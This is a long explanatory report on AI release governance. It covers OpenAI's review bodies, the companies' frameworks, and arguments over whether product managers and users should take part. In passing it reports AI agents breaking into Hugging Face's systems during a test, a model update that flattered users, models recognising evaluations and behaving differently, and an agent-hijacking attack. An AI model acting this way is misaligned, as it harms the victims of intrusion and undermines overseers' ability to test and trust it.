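# Who takes part in AI model release decisions, and the case for including product managers and users

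## How a model release is decided, and what it means to be represented

A release decision is an AI company's choice of whether to make a newly trained model available to people outside the company, and on what conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the largest developers, have each published a safety framework. This document sets out how the company tests a model for dangerous abilities and what it must do about them before release. The procedure usually involves a review body, a standing group that examines the evidence on a model's risks and either advises on the release decision or makes it.

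These frameworks concern disasters, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, and specialists in AI safety do most of the work. Most people use a released model for ordinary purposes, such as drafting letters, writing code or keeping them company. This leads to the complaint that the product managers who know how people use a model, and the users themselves, have no part in deciding whether it is released. The complaint is harder to test than it sounds, because a release involves a chain of decisions, and a person can take part in each one in several ways.

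### From a trained model to a public release

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is a convenient example because it has published both the stages of its release process and much of the procedure. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an OpenAI post of 18 November, describes three stages, with a safety review between each stage and the next. During research, staff train and test a model inside sandboxes, closed computing environments that limit what it can reach, with no live internet access. During internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the post, they can give it access to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages and its code, and the company then relies more on real-time monitoring and on the model's alignment, its tendency to act as people intend. External deployment makes the model available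 to people and organisations more broadly.

Formal review has also moved earlier. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two months later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase of training that rewards good results. Someone who joins the discussion only at the last meeting arrives after the company has trained the model, defended it in at least one review and put it to work among its own staff.

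OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of the company's safety framework, gives the fullest account of that last step. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, so details may change (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). The 2025 version describes the process as follows.

Staff first test the model with automated evaluations. Each has a score, fixed in advance, at which the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. To try to measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model, staff test a version that rarely refuses requests. If the automated results leave doubt, they can also have experts attack the system by hand, run laboratory studies, or ask outside organisations to evaluate it, all of which take longer.

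Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), OpenAI's internal review body. The SAG may conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that the evidence is insufficient to decide. For a model above a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could occur, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, and the remaining risk.

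The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. OpenAI asks the group to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The chief executive or someone they designate, whom the framework calls OpenAI Leadership, decides whether to accept the remaining risk and deploy the model, and may do so without the SAG's participation.

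The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the board committee that oversees release decisions, sits above the executive. It can call for reports and review a decision, and the board can reverse one. It is less clear how often each body takes part. In the November post, OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, without saying how many are.

A decision to release can come with strict conditions. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its framework. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI tied the release to stronger safeguards. It held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

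The process continues after release. OpenAI (2026) issued its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May as a companion document explaining how its practices fit Californian and European law. Under this framework, the company records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail. Teams then monitor how people use the model and, as OpenAI (2025) described in an update for the Paris AI summit, pass what they learn back to the colleagues who work on safety earlier in development. The company can learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, regulators or the press, and from end users through support tickets and reporting forms.

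Since November 2026, four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) have had an agreement with OpenAI to assess its models and safeguards, with access to unreleased models, training data and researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The article does not mention any role for them in deciding whether a model is released.

### Risk review and launch review

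The SAG process considers only whether a model could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI defines this as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Its framework tracks three routes to such harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. The companion framework of 2026 sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, but that is still far above any harm that occurs in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot.

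Software companies also hold a different kind of review before they ship, called a product launch review. In this meeting or series of sign-offs, the company decides whether a product is ready by asking whether it works reliably, whether people want it, what it costs to run, whether the lawyers approve and whether support staff can handle it. Product, engineering, design, legal and commercial staff usually take part. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers a different subject, does not describe such a review.

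Which review matters more depends on what the company is about to release. OpenAI applies its framework to every new frontier model it plans to release, and to changes large enough that the existing reports no longer apply. The framework also covers smaller updates if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability, and the SAG decides doubtful cases. An update that makes a chat assistant warmer or briefer, without making it more capable of anything dangerous, may well need no new risk review, so the decision would rest entirely on the launch review. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025 because it flattered users was roughly this kind of change.

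A product manager could thus be absent from a model's risk review and still dominate its launch review a week later. The reverse could be true of a safety specialist. Anyone who claims that one of them is "not in the room" needs to specify which review they mean.

Some harms, most clearly persuasion, also fall between the two. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and handles it through rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI brought the topic back as "harmful manipulation" in the companion framework, where it calls its approach exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may suit the problem better than testing before it. If so, much of the judgement about how a model influences its users happens after they have started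 using it.

### Product managers and the different people called users

A product manager is the employee responsible for what a product does, whom it serves, and whether it succeeds. They choose which of the many possible features engineers build first, write down what each should do, pick the measures of success, and often judge when the result is good enough to ship. To make these decisions well, they interview customers, read complaints and follow usage data. A good product manager might know, for example, that people use a coding assistant mostly to understand other people's code, or that they abandon a voice feature after the second misheard word.

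Product managers know less about people who left the product or never used it than about current users. Their knowledge of users gives them no special insight into whether a model could help with a pathogen. They also have a stake in the release decision, because companies commonly judge them by growth, retention or revenue.

Arguments about representing users often conflate three groups. End users use the released system themselves. Business customers build on the model or buy it for others, such as a bank that uses it for its help desk or a software firm that sells a tutoring app. Other people are affected by the system without using it, such as a job applicant whose CV it ranks or a pensioner who gets a fraudulent call that someone scripted with its help.

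OpenAI separates the first two groups. Since October 2026 its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, has required models to understand what users, developers and OpenAI each intend, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported. People who are affected by the system but don't use it are not among those three parties, and are presumably covered by the document's separate aim of minimising harm. In the Preparedness Framework, users mostly appear as a hazard. Whole tables deal with "malicious users" and how to stop them, and ordinary users appear as a source of reports about what went wrong.

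These groups' interests can conflict, and a release decision often has to choose among them because it is seldom a simple yes or no. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) suggests that companies set out the choice as a grid. The rows are groups, from governments and trusted auditors to researchers and the general public, and the columns are kinds of access, from a chat window to a full download of the model. Each cell is a separate decision with its own risks and benefits. Kembery and Reed judged that companies were then making these decisions in an ad hoc and opaque way. They also warned that a company may favour a form of access because it brings in paying customers, even where it strengthens malicious actors. A large business customer may therefore influence a decision without taking part in it, since it can take its money elsewhere,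 whereas losing a single end user would not change a company's revenue forecast.

### Five degrees of representation

Saying a group is represented in a decision can mean very little or a great deal. In a hypothetical case, seven people at an AI company meet to decide on an update to its chat assistant. The old version asked questions before answering, while the new one guesses what the person meant and answers at once. Some people use the assistant to help fill in disability benefit claims, and a wrong guess can lead to a rejected claim weeks later.

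At the lowest degree of representation, the people in the meeting have only data about the claimants. A slide shows the result of an A/B test, in which the company gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of other users. Ratings rose, and more people came back the next day. Those figures include the claimants, but they are few, and they gave their ratings before any claim had failed.

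At the next degree of representation, an employee speaks for users. The assistant's product manager has read the support tickets and tells the meeting that people with official forms relied on the questions. She may well be right, but she also has a launch date to keep, and no claimant chose her or can correct her. Data and staff are both representation by proxy, since they stand in for a group that is absent.

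At the third degree, a claimant joins as a member who may speak. He is a lay member, chosen by the company because he is not a specialist. He describes how the assistant guessed a date wrongly and how the rejection affected him, which none of the slides covered. The other six members can still ship the update regardless of what he says.

If he has a vote, he has the fourth degree of representation. He decides the outcome when the other six split evenly, but if they all vote against him, he loses six to one and the minutes record his dissent.

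The fifth degree is a veto. The update waits until he consents, so the company has to bargain with him, perhaps by keeping the questions for official forms. But a veto also lets one claimant hold up a change that far more people like, and those people did not choose him either.

A member's degree means little if the body itself has little power. If the seven only advise a chief executive, a member's vote or veto affects only the recommendation. Since OpenAI's leadership can act without the SAG, even a veto inside that group would not stop a release. In 2023 OpenAI described a body that did have this power, the Deployment Safety Board, which it ran jointly with Microsoft, its partner and investor. Either company needed the board's approval before deploying a model above a certain level of capability, so a business partner has held something close to the fifth degree. GPT-4 was the first model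 to come before the board.

### What the disagreement turns on

One view is that safety specialists alone should make the release decision, because judging severe harm takes expertise and distance from commercial pressure. Another is that product staff should also take part, because they know how people use the system and where it fails them. A third is that users should take part too, because they live with the consequences, and employees who speak for them also answer to the company.

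The dispute over representation is partly about values, namely whether people have a right to a say in what affects them even if their say improves nothing. The rest depends on facts, such as whether a review body's members or its written rules determine which harms count. If the rules limit the body to considering mass casualties, a benefits claimant with a full vote still cannot make it consider a rejected claim, and effort would be better spent on changing the rules than on adding members. If members have discretion, it matters more who they are.

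The case for including product staff and users also assumes that ratings, return visits and complaints reveal harm that laboratory tests miss. These signals may sometimes hide harm, as when people enjoy an assistant that agrees with them too readily, or when the harm appears long after they gave a good rating. It is also unclear whether lay members would change release decisions or mostly defer to the experts. AI companies have little experience with this, but medicine has much more because lay people have sat on its review panels for decades.

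## Who sits on the bodies that review releases

OpenAI has published how it chooses the members of its main review body, but not their names. Without a list of names, outsiders can still check the claim that product managers are absent against the published rules, which set out who appoints members and what members can do.

### The Safety Advisory Group

The rules for the SAG are in Appendix B of OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework. OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, appoints the members and the chair. Members serve for one year. Leadership can reappoint them, which OpenAI presents as a way to keep experience in the group while bringing in new people. The appendix doesn't set a number of members or a quorum, or reserve a seat for any department.

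The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and OpenAI expects that role to rotate. The appendix does not mention a vote. Ordinary members can speak but have no guaranteed say in the outcome, which puts them at the third of the five degrees of representation.

The group as a whole is in a similar position, because the chief executive can act without it. OpenAI specifies that the SAG cannot "filibuster", a US Senate term for blocking a decision by refusing to let debate end. For example, the SAG could not delay a Monday launch by withholding its recommendation until it got six more weeks of testing.

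Suppose leadership appointed a product manager to the SAG. She warns that a proposed filter against chemical weapons will also block ordinary questions from chemistry teachers, who will move to a competitor's model with weaker safeguards. The biosecurity specialists disagree. The chair decides what the group recommends, leadership accepts or rejects it, and at the end of the year leadership decides whether she stays. She may persuade the chair with a good argument, but she can't force a decision, and neither can a safety specialist who wants to stop a release.

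It is unclear whether leadership's control over appointments weakens the group. A chief executive is more likely to listen to advisers he picked, but a member who wants a second term has some reason not to oppose him too often. Appendix B has no rules against removing a member early or on conflicts of interest. OpenAI's protocols for the outside organisations that assess its models, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, do include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

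The SAG has more control over which dangers the company tests for. It reviews proposed changes to the framework, advises leadership on investments that later models will require, and can ask for independent expert opinions. It also approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm and form the basis of OpenAI's tests. A product manager on the SAG could therefore influence those tests months before a launch. Much of the group's work would be far outside her expertise, since OpenAI wants its "diversity of perspectives" for judging evidence about catastrophic risk.

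Employees without a seat on the SAG can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, and can report a suspected breach of the framework. This includes product managers, although OpenAI does not promise to give them the summary before the model ships.

### Whether the 2026 rewrite has changed these rules

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributed the decision to the Hugging Face break-in and to signs that Astra might be at the Critical level. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model behind the break-in because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging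 Face Incident* described the plan more mildly, as an effort to "evolve" the framework.

OpenAI does not appear to have replaced the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework by mid-November 2026. When it classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, it cited the framework and linked to its post about that version. Later that month the company said it was working on a framework to codify its new training safeguards, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. That may be a separate document, because the safeguards covered only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

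On 5 November OpenAI gave another model the same rating, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. In its 18 November post, OpenAI still described the SAG as a reviewing body and the SSC as an overseeing one. So Appendix B is probably still the best public description of the procedure, though the company may already be using newer internal rules.

In the 2025 text, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. Astra seems to have reached that level before the update, and OpenAI set out the safeguards it required in a post about that model alone. The new version should go through the procedure in Appendix B, in which the SAG makes a recommendation and leadership decides. The people who hold these powers now will therefore also decide whether to share them.

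### Who can propose a change to the rules

OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 as a companion to its Preparedness Framework, which it said remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document is more specific about who can ask for changes to it: the SAG, the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership.

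The legal department then runs the process with "relevant internal stakeholders". It presents important changes to the SSC and to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union. Those directors also oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, so they are another review body. The framework does not name them.

The listed officers work in safety, security, compliance and law. None is a head of product, although "executive leadership" could include one and the lawyers can consult product staff. A product manager who thought the company was neglecting an everyday harm would have to persuade one of the listed officers to propose a change.

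Users have no right to propose changes either. OpenAI says it may seek input from outside experts "and other stakeholders", which could include users but does not commit the company to asking them. Their only specific role is to help detect incidents through feedback. If a woman reports that the assistant recommended a dangerous dose of medicine to her father, staff decide whether this is a safety incident and how serious it is, and she has no part in that decision.

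User reports can affect a later release, however. OpenAI lists the absence of significant failures in user reports from earlier deployments as one way to show that a model consistently acts on human values. A pattern of complaints about one model could therefore weaken the case for releasing its successor. Here users are represented only by data, which is the lowest degree of representation, and this depends on their noticing the harm and reporting it.

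### The Safety and Security Committee

The SSC is easier to examine because OpenAI has named its members. It began in May 2024 as a temporary group with 90 days to make recommendations. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman (chief executive) (OpenAI, 2024). SD Times' *OpenAI forms new Safety and Security Committee* also lists five employees as members: Aleksander Madry, Lilian Weng, John Schulman, Matt Knight and Jakub Pachocki.

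All five staff members worked in research, safety or security, and none ran a product. OpenAI has rarely said which of its staff sit on a safety body. This example only modestly supports the claim that product managers are absent from bodies that review releases, because the committee's first task was to review the company's processes, not to decide on a particular release.

In September 2024 OpenAI turned the SSC into an independent board committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) listed four members, and Altman and the employees were no longer among them. The chair was Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said his research focuses mainly on AI safety, alignment and robustness. The others were D'Angelo; Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general and former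 head of the National Security Agency.

D'Angelo is the member closest to consumer products. He co-founded and runs Quora, a public question-and-answer website, and was once chief technology officer of Facebook. According to Inside Philanthropy, he is the only remaining director from the board that briefly removed Altman in November 2023. He presumably knows how usage figures and launch dates put pressure on a company. But he sits on the committee as a director of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and has no mandate to represent ChatGPT's users or product staff.

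Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. While at OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of the models' answers. He left in 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, according to Sizov (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. The OpenAI Foundation points to his work under two administrations at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. He will attend board meetings of OpenAI Group, the company, as a non-voting observer.

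In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) described a meaningful risk that AI progress would lead to an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He said that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify. His appointment gives the committee a second AI safety specialist, whose main concern is extreme risks.

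OpenAI seems to have last published a full list of members in 2024. Later announcements and press profiles confirm that Kolter, D'Angelo and Christiano are members, but it is less certain that Nakasone and Seligman still serve.

Descriptions of the committee's power vary. In the 2024 post, OpenAI gave the SSC, together with the full board, the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed. Inside Philanthropy writes that the committee can also require fixes. Sizov writes that it makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases a model such as Astra.

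That last version is stronger than the published rules, under which the chief executive decides and the board may reverse him. The difference may be small in practice when the committee acts, because if it can delay a launch indefinitely, it can stop it. If the committee does nothing, though, the model ships. In October 2025, state regulators in California and Delaware gave the committee's work more weight by making Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI adopt a structure better suited to raising capital, as Fortune (2025) reported.

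The committee's remit is also wider than the SAG's. Kolter told the Associated Press, in the interview Fortune carried, that it covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues" raised by widely used AI systems. The article's examples include a chatbot so badly designed that it harms people's mental health. The SSC could therefore consider harms that fall well below the SAG's threshold.

However, someone has to bring that kind of harm to the committee's attention. Company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and representatives of the safety and security teams meet with it regularly. In the 2024 post, OpenAI did not mention similar contact with product staff or users, who may be the first to notice such harm.

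### Advisers who know about users

OpenAI consults people who study how its products affect ordinary users. *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes a council of outside specialists that OpenAI set up in October 2025 to advise on ChatGPT and its video product, Sora. Their job is to ask questions and help define healthy interaction with AI for different ages. OpenAI had already consulted many of them informally, for instance while developing parental controls.

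The council has eight members, with backgrounds in psychology, psychiatry and the study of how people use computers, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*. They come from institutions such as Harvard Medical School, Stanford and Oxford. Their knowledge may be more useful than a single user's experience, because a psychiatrist who has treated hundreds of teenagers can recognise a pattern that one teenager can't. But they were chosen by OpenAI, not by the users whose interests they consider. Neither announcement gives them a role in release decisions.

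Another group of advisers, which OpenAI appointed to help a commission on its nonprofit work, has even less to do with releases. Daniel Zingale, a longtime human rights campaigner who once ran California's Department of Managed Health Care, convenes the group. Its members may know a good deal about vulnerable communities, but they don't review models.

OpenAI's governance is also sometimes linked to a "Mission Advisory Council". It is unclear what that body is or whether it has any role in releases, so it can't count as evidence that users are represented.

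### What companies have published

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists accountability as a common element of AI companies' published safety policies. The companies say they intend to set up internal and external oversight. METR also stresses that each policy is different, so OpenAI's practice is a poor guide to who reviews releases at other companies.

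| Body | Published members or roles | Who appoints them | Advises or decides | Product or user role named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders from several departments, no names | OpenAI Leadership | Advises | No |
| OpenAI: OpenAI Leadership | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive picks the delegate | Decides | No |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Kolter (chair), D'Angelo and Christiano; Nakasone and Seligman on the 2024 list | The board | Oversees; can delay a release with the full board, which can reverse a decision | No, though D'Angelo runs a consumer website |
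| OpenAI: directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited | No names in the framework | Not stated in the framework | Oversee systemic risk for EU purposes | No |
| OpenAI: Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | Eight outside specialists | OpenAI | Advises on products | Users' well-being is its subject; no seat for a user |
| Anthropic | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |
| Google DeepMind | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |
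| Meta | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |
| Microsoft | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |
| Amazon | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |
| xAI | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |

The rows for the other six companies are not evidence either way. Some of those companies may well name a product executive or publish fuller membership lists than OpenAI does.

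### Changes in OpenAI's safety staff in 2026

A review body depends on the staff who prepare its evidence, and at OpenAI that staff changed a great deal in 2026. Early in the year, the company disbanded its mission alignment team and moved the team's seven employees elsewhere, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported. OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote its stated mission of making sure that very advanced AI benefits everyone. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and has since reportedly left.

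A larger change came in July, when Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. Stan (2026) relayed these details from Wired in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* and noted that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

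In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. Under an earlier version of the framework, that team did the technical work behind the SAG's reviews. It ran evaluations, forecast risks and regularly reported the results to the group. OpenAI denied the newspaper's account. A spokesperson said the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

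The two accounts overlap more than OpenAI's denial suggests. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that in both, senior staff are in charge of separate subjects. She originally argued that no single team now had an overall view, and added OpenAI's denial a day later. She also acknowledged that her publication should have asked the company for comment first.

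It is unclear whether anyone still combines the separate assessments before they reach the SAG. Jain may do so, since all three areas report to her. If nobody does, less attention could go to risks that involve two areas, such as a model using its hacking skills to get around the controls on its own training.

Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, also left that summer after less than a year. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*, citing the Financial Times, said she was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist. It warned against assuming that the people who left shared a complaint. None of the reports places Bakalar on the SAG, so it isn't known whether she took part in release reviews before she left.

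OpenAI defends the merger by arguing that safety work is more effective when it is close to model development. Tom's Guide explained that if a safety team arrives at the end, others have already made many of the decisions that shaped the model, and that working with the developers lets the team catch problems earlier. But safety staff may find it harder to oppose colleagues whose job is to make the model more capable, especially when both report to the same person.

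There is a little evidence on OpenAI's side. Glaese held up work that August until it met new safety requirements. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quoted her as saying that however long that took, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads". A vice president responsible for both research and safety was evidently willing to slow research, but she did so a month after a public break-in, when the company had strong reasons to be careful. It is harder to know how she would handle a doubtful test result in a quiet month with a competitor about to launch.

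These changes brought safety staff closer to the researchers who build the models, but seem to have made little difference for product managers and users. The reports of the changes don't mention anyone from product joining a review body, or any new role for users.

### Whether product managers and users are absent

The claim that product managers are absent can mean that no published rule gives them a place. In that sense, it is correct for OpenAI's two frameworks, neither of which names a product role on the SAG or among the officers who can propose changes. Leadership could remove every product person from the review without breaking either document.

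OpenAI's description of the SAG gives some reason to doubt the stronger claim that no product person takes part at all. OpenAI calls it an "internal, cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders", and had also called it "cross-functional" two months earlier. In a software company, the term normally means that people from several departments work together, often including product. But a group drawn from research, security, law and policy would also fit the description. The phrase makes it somewhat more likely that a product leader belongs to the SAG, but we can't infer from it how much that person would influence the group's advice.

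Showing that product staff attend would require a published membership list, minutes or a participant's account. OpenAI has committed to documenting the SAG's decisions and reasoning and, for major releases, to publishing the scope of its tests and its reasons for deploying the model. These commitments don't cover who was present. Tom's Guide observed that most people see only the result, not which researchers wanted more testing or how often a concern changed a launch.

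Commercial interests have a place in the decision regardless of who sits on the SAG, because the chief executive makes it and is responsible for the company's revenue as well as its safety. He can also delegate the decision, and the framework places no limit on whom he chooses, whether a head of research or a head of product. A product executive might therefore make the final decision without having a seat on the SAG.

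Users are in a weaker position than product managers. The SAG is currently defined as a group of OpenAI leaders, so users from outside the company can't be members. The SSC consists of directors, none of whom has a mandate to represent users. The specialists on the well-being council advise on how products should treat people but, according to published accounts, have no say in whether a model ships. User input reaches the release process mainly through complaints and usage data.

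OpenAI could publish which departments the SAG's members come from. This would settle the question about product managers without revealing anything sensitive.

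## The case for leaving the decision to safety specialists

OpenAI's published rules do not guarantee product managers or users a place in its risk review, and there is a serious case for keeping it that way. On this view, a few trained people should judge whether a model could cause severe harm. If the company worries that they are too inward-looking, it should add outside specialists rather than product staff.

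### Evidence that takes training to read

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on websites for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the CAISI team found two security flaws but at first thought them useless to an attacker because of other protections. The team then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites.

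It took people who knew both conventional computer security and AI agents to see that the product might still be unsafe. Anyone who read only the first finding, two flaws that nobody could exploit, might reasonably have called the product safe.

Low test scores are just as easy to misread, because the model may lack the ability, the testers may have prompted it poorly, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists the last of these, called evaluation awareness, among the limits of testing only the finished model.

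Training helps less in deciding how much risk to accept. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023), a guide to setting up bodies that oversee an AI company's conduct, describes setting that level as extremely difficult. A biologist may estimate that a model slightly raises the chance of an attack, but she isn't trained to judge whether better medical information for millions of people is worth that risk. Specialists can correctly answer that people who don't understand the estimate can't weigh it either, but the biologist could explain it to them.

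Some of the evidence is also dangerous to circulate. A report showing that a model can help with a weapon may have to describe that help, and every extra reader makes a leak more likely. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that companies also fear visiting evaluators could carry trade secrets to a competitor. When the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring in summer 2026, each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices.

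Secrecy is a good reason to keep the group small and vet its members, but a weaker reason to exclude a profession, since a product manager can keep a secret as well as a biologist can.

### The three lines of defence

Conflict of interest is a better reason to exclude product managers. Suppose one runs a tutoring app and will get a bonus if it reaches a million pupils by December. A week before the school year starts, a test of the app's safety filter comes back inconclusive, and repeating it would take a month. Even if she is honest, she may find reasons to think the filter is fine.

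Banks and many other companies manage risk with a model called the three lines of defence. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how an AI company could adopt it.

The people who develop and provide the product form the first line. They are responsible for identifying its risks, estimating how likely and serious they are, reducing them, and reporting the results. Schuett puts the manager of an individual AI product at the lowest level of this line in a large technology company, so the tutoring app's manager belongs here. Managers of broader product areas sit above her, and an executive such as the chief technology officer is at the top.

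The second line is mainly risk management, legal and compliance staff. They supply knowledge she lacks, such as how to attack a safety filter, and help write the procedures she follows. They also monitor how she manages the risks and challenge her when they disagree. In this case they would tell her that an inconclusive result doesn't count as a pass.

The third line is internal auditors, who are independent of management and check both the product manager and the staff who are supposed to challenge her. They might discover that the risk team has accepted inconclusive results at the last four launches. They report directly to the board, which can replace the chief executive and would otherwise depend on executives for information. Outside auditors can provide a further check.

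The product manager has a substantial role in managing risk because she is close to the product. But if she also gave the final approval for her own launch, nobody without a stake in the launch would have checked her judgement. Schuett cites Arndorfer and Minto's work on banks, which found that risk-takers have historically had incentives to choose profit over lower risk.

AI companies face similar pressure. Schuett and colleagues mention that Google announced it would "recalibrate" how much risk it would take after OpenAI released ChatGPT. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general alleged the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested that claim yet.

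However, the three lines model gives specialists less power than this argument requires. Schuett counts a legal team as part of the second line only if it advises and has no power to decide. Executives still decide, under the board's oversight, as they do at OpenAI. The model is a good argument for having specialists check a launch, but not for giving them control of it.

Researchers can have a conflict of interest too. Schuett assigns the first line of defense at a research lab to the research leads, who may want a year's work released as much as any product manager does. He also reports the criticism that risk staff are often too close to the people they are meant to challenge and come to share their appetite for risk. OpenAI's merger of safety and research in July 2026 is open to the same criticism. A company that excludes product managers because of their incentives should apply the same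 rule to the people who trained the model.

It is also unclear how well the three lines work. The model spread quickly after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence is a small opinion survey about internal audit alone. It covered 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany and found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units did. Schuett still thinks the model would probably uncover some gaps that companies now miss, though he presents this only as a judgement of plausibility.

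### Small groups and clear responsibility

A larger body takes longer to agree. Schuett and colleagues note that small groups discuss and reach consensus more easily, while large ones can handle more cases and include a wider range of people. The boards they compared ranged from 8 members at Google to 22 at Meta. They also warn that a board may be unable to act if it requires too large a majority or too many members present.

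Slow deliberation can make a release safer if the model can't ship until the group agrees, because disagreement then delays it. But if twenty SAG members were still arguing on the day of the decision, the chief executive could go ahead without them. Someone who wants the SAG to restrain releases therefore has a reason to keep it small.

Large groups also make it harder to say who was responsible. Schuett quotes a common complaint about the three lines of defence: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". If biologists, lawyers, product managers and users all approve a release that goes wrong, each can say they relied on the others. But adding specialists has the same effect. Schuett and colleagues point out that when a company creates an additional board to assess risks, other teams may assess them less carefully.

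One member with a conflict of interest has more influence in a group of five than in a group of twenty, so a small group needs someone outside it to check its work.

### Bringing in outside specialists

Schuett and colleagues describe a trade-off between internal and external boards. Employees on an internal board know the company and get information easily, but management can disband the board, and they may fear for their careers if they oppose a launch. Outsiders on an external board are more independent and can bind the company by contract, but they learn less about what happens inside it.

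Independence is of limited use to reviewers who have no power over the decision. Axon, which makes tasers, announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned in 2022, which was the strongest protest available to them.

In embedded evaluation, staff of an outside organisation work inside the company for a time and examine its models, records and procedures, to combine an insider's access with an outsider's independence. Apollo Research argues that embedding is necessary because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally, and because much depends on the controls around the model. It says that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in.

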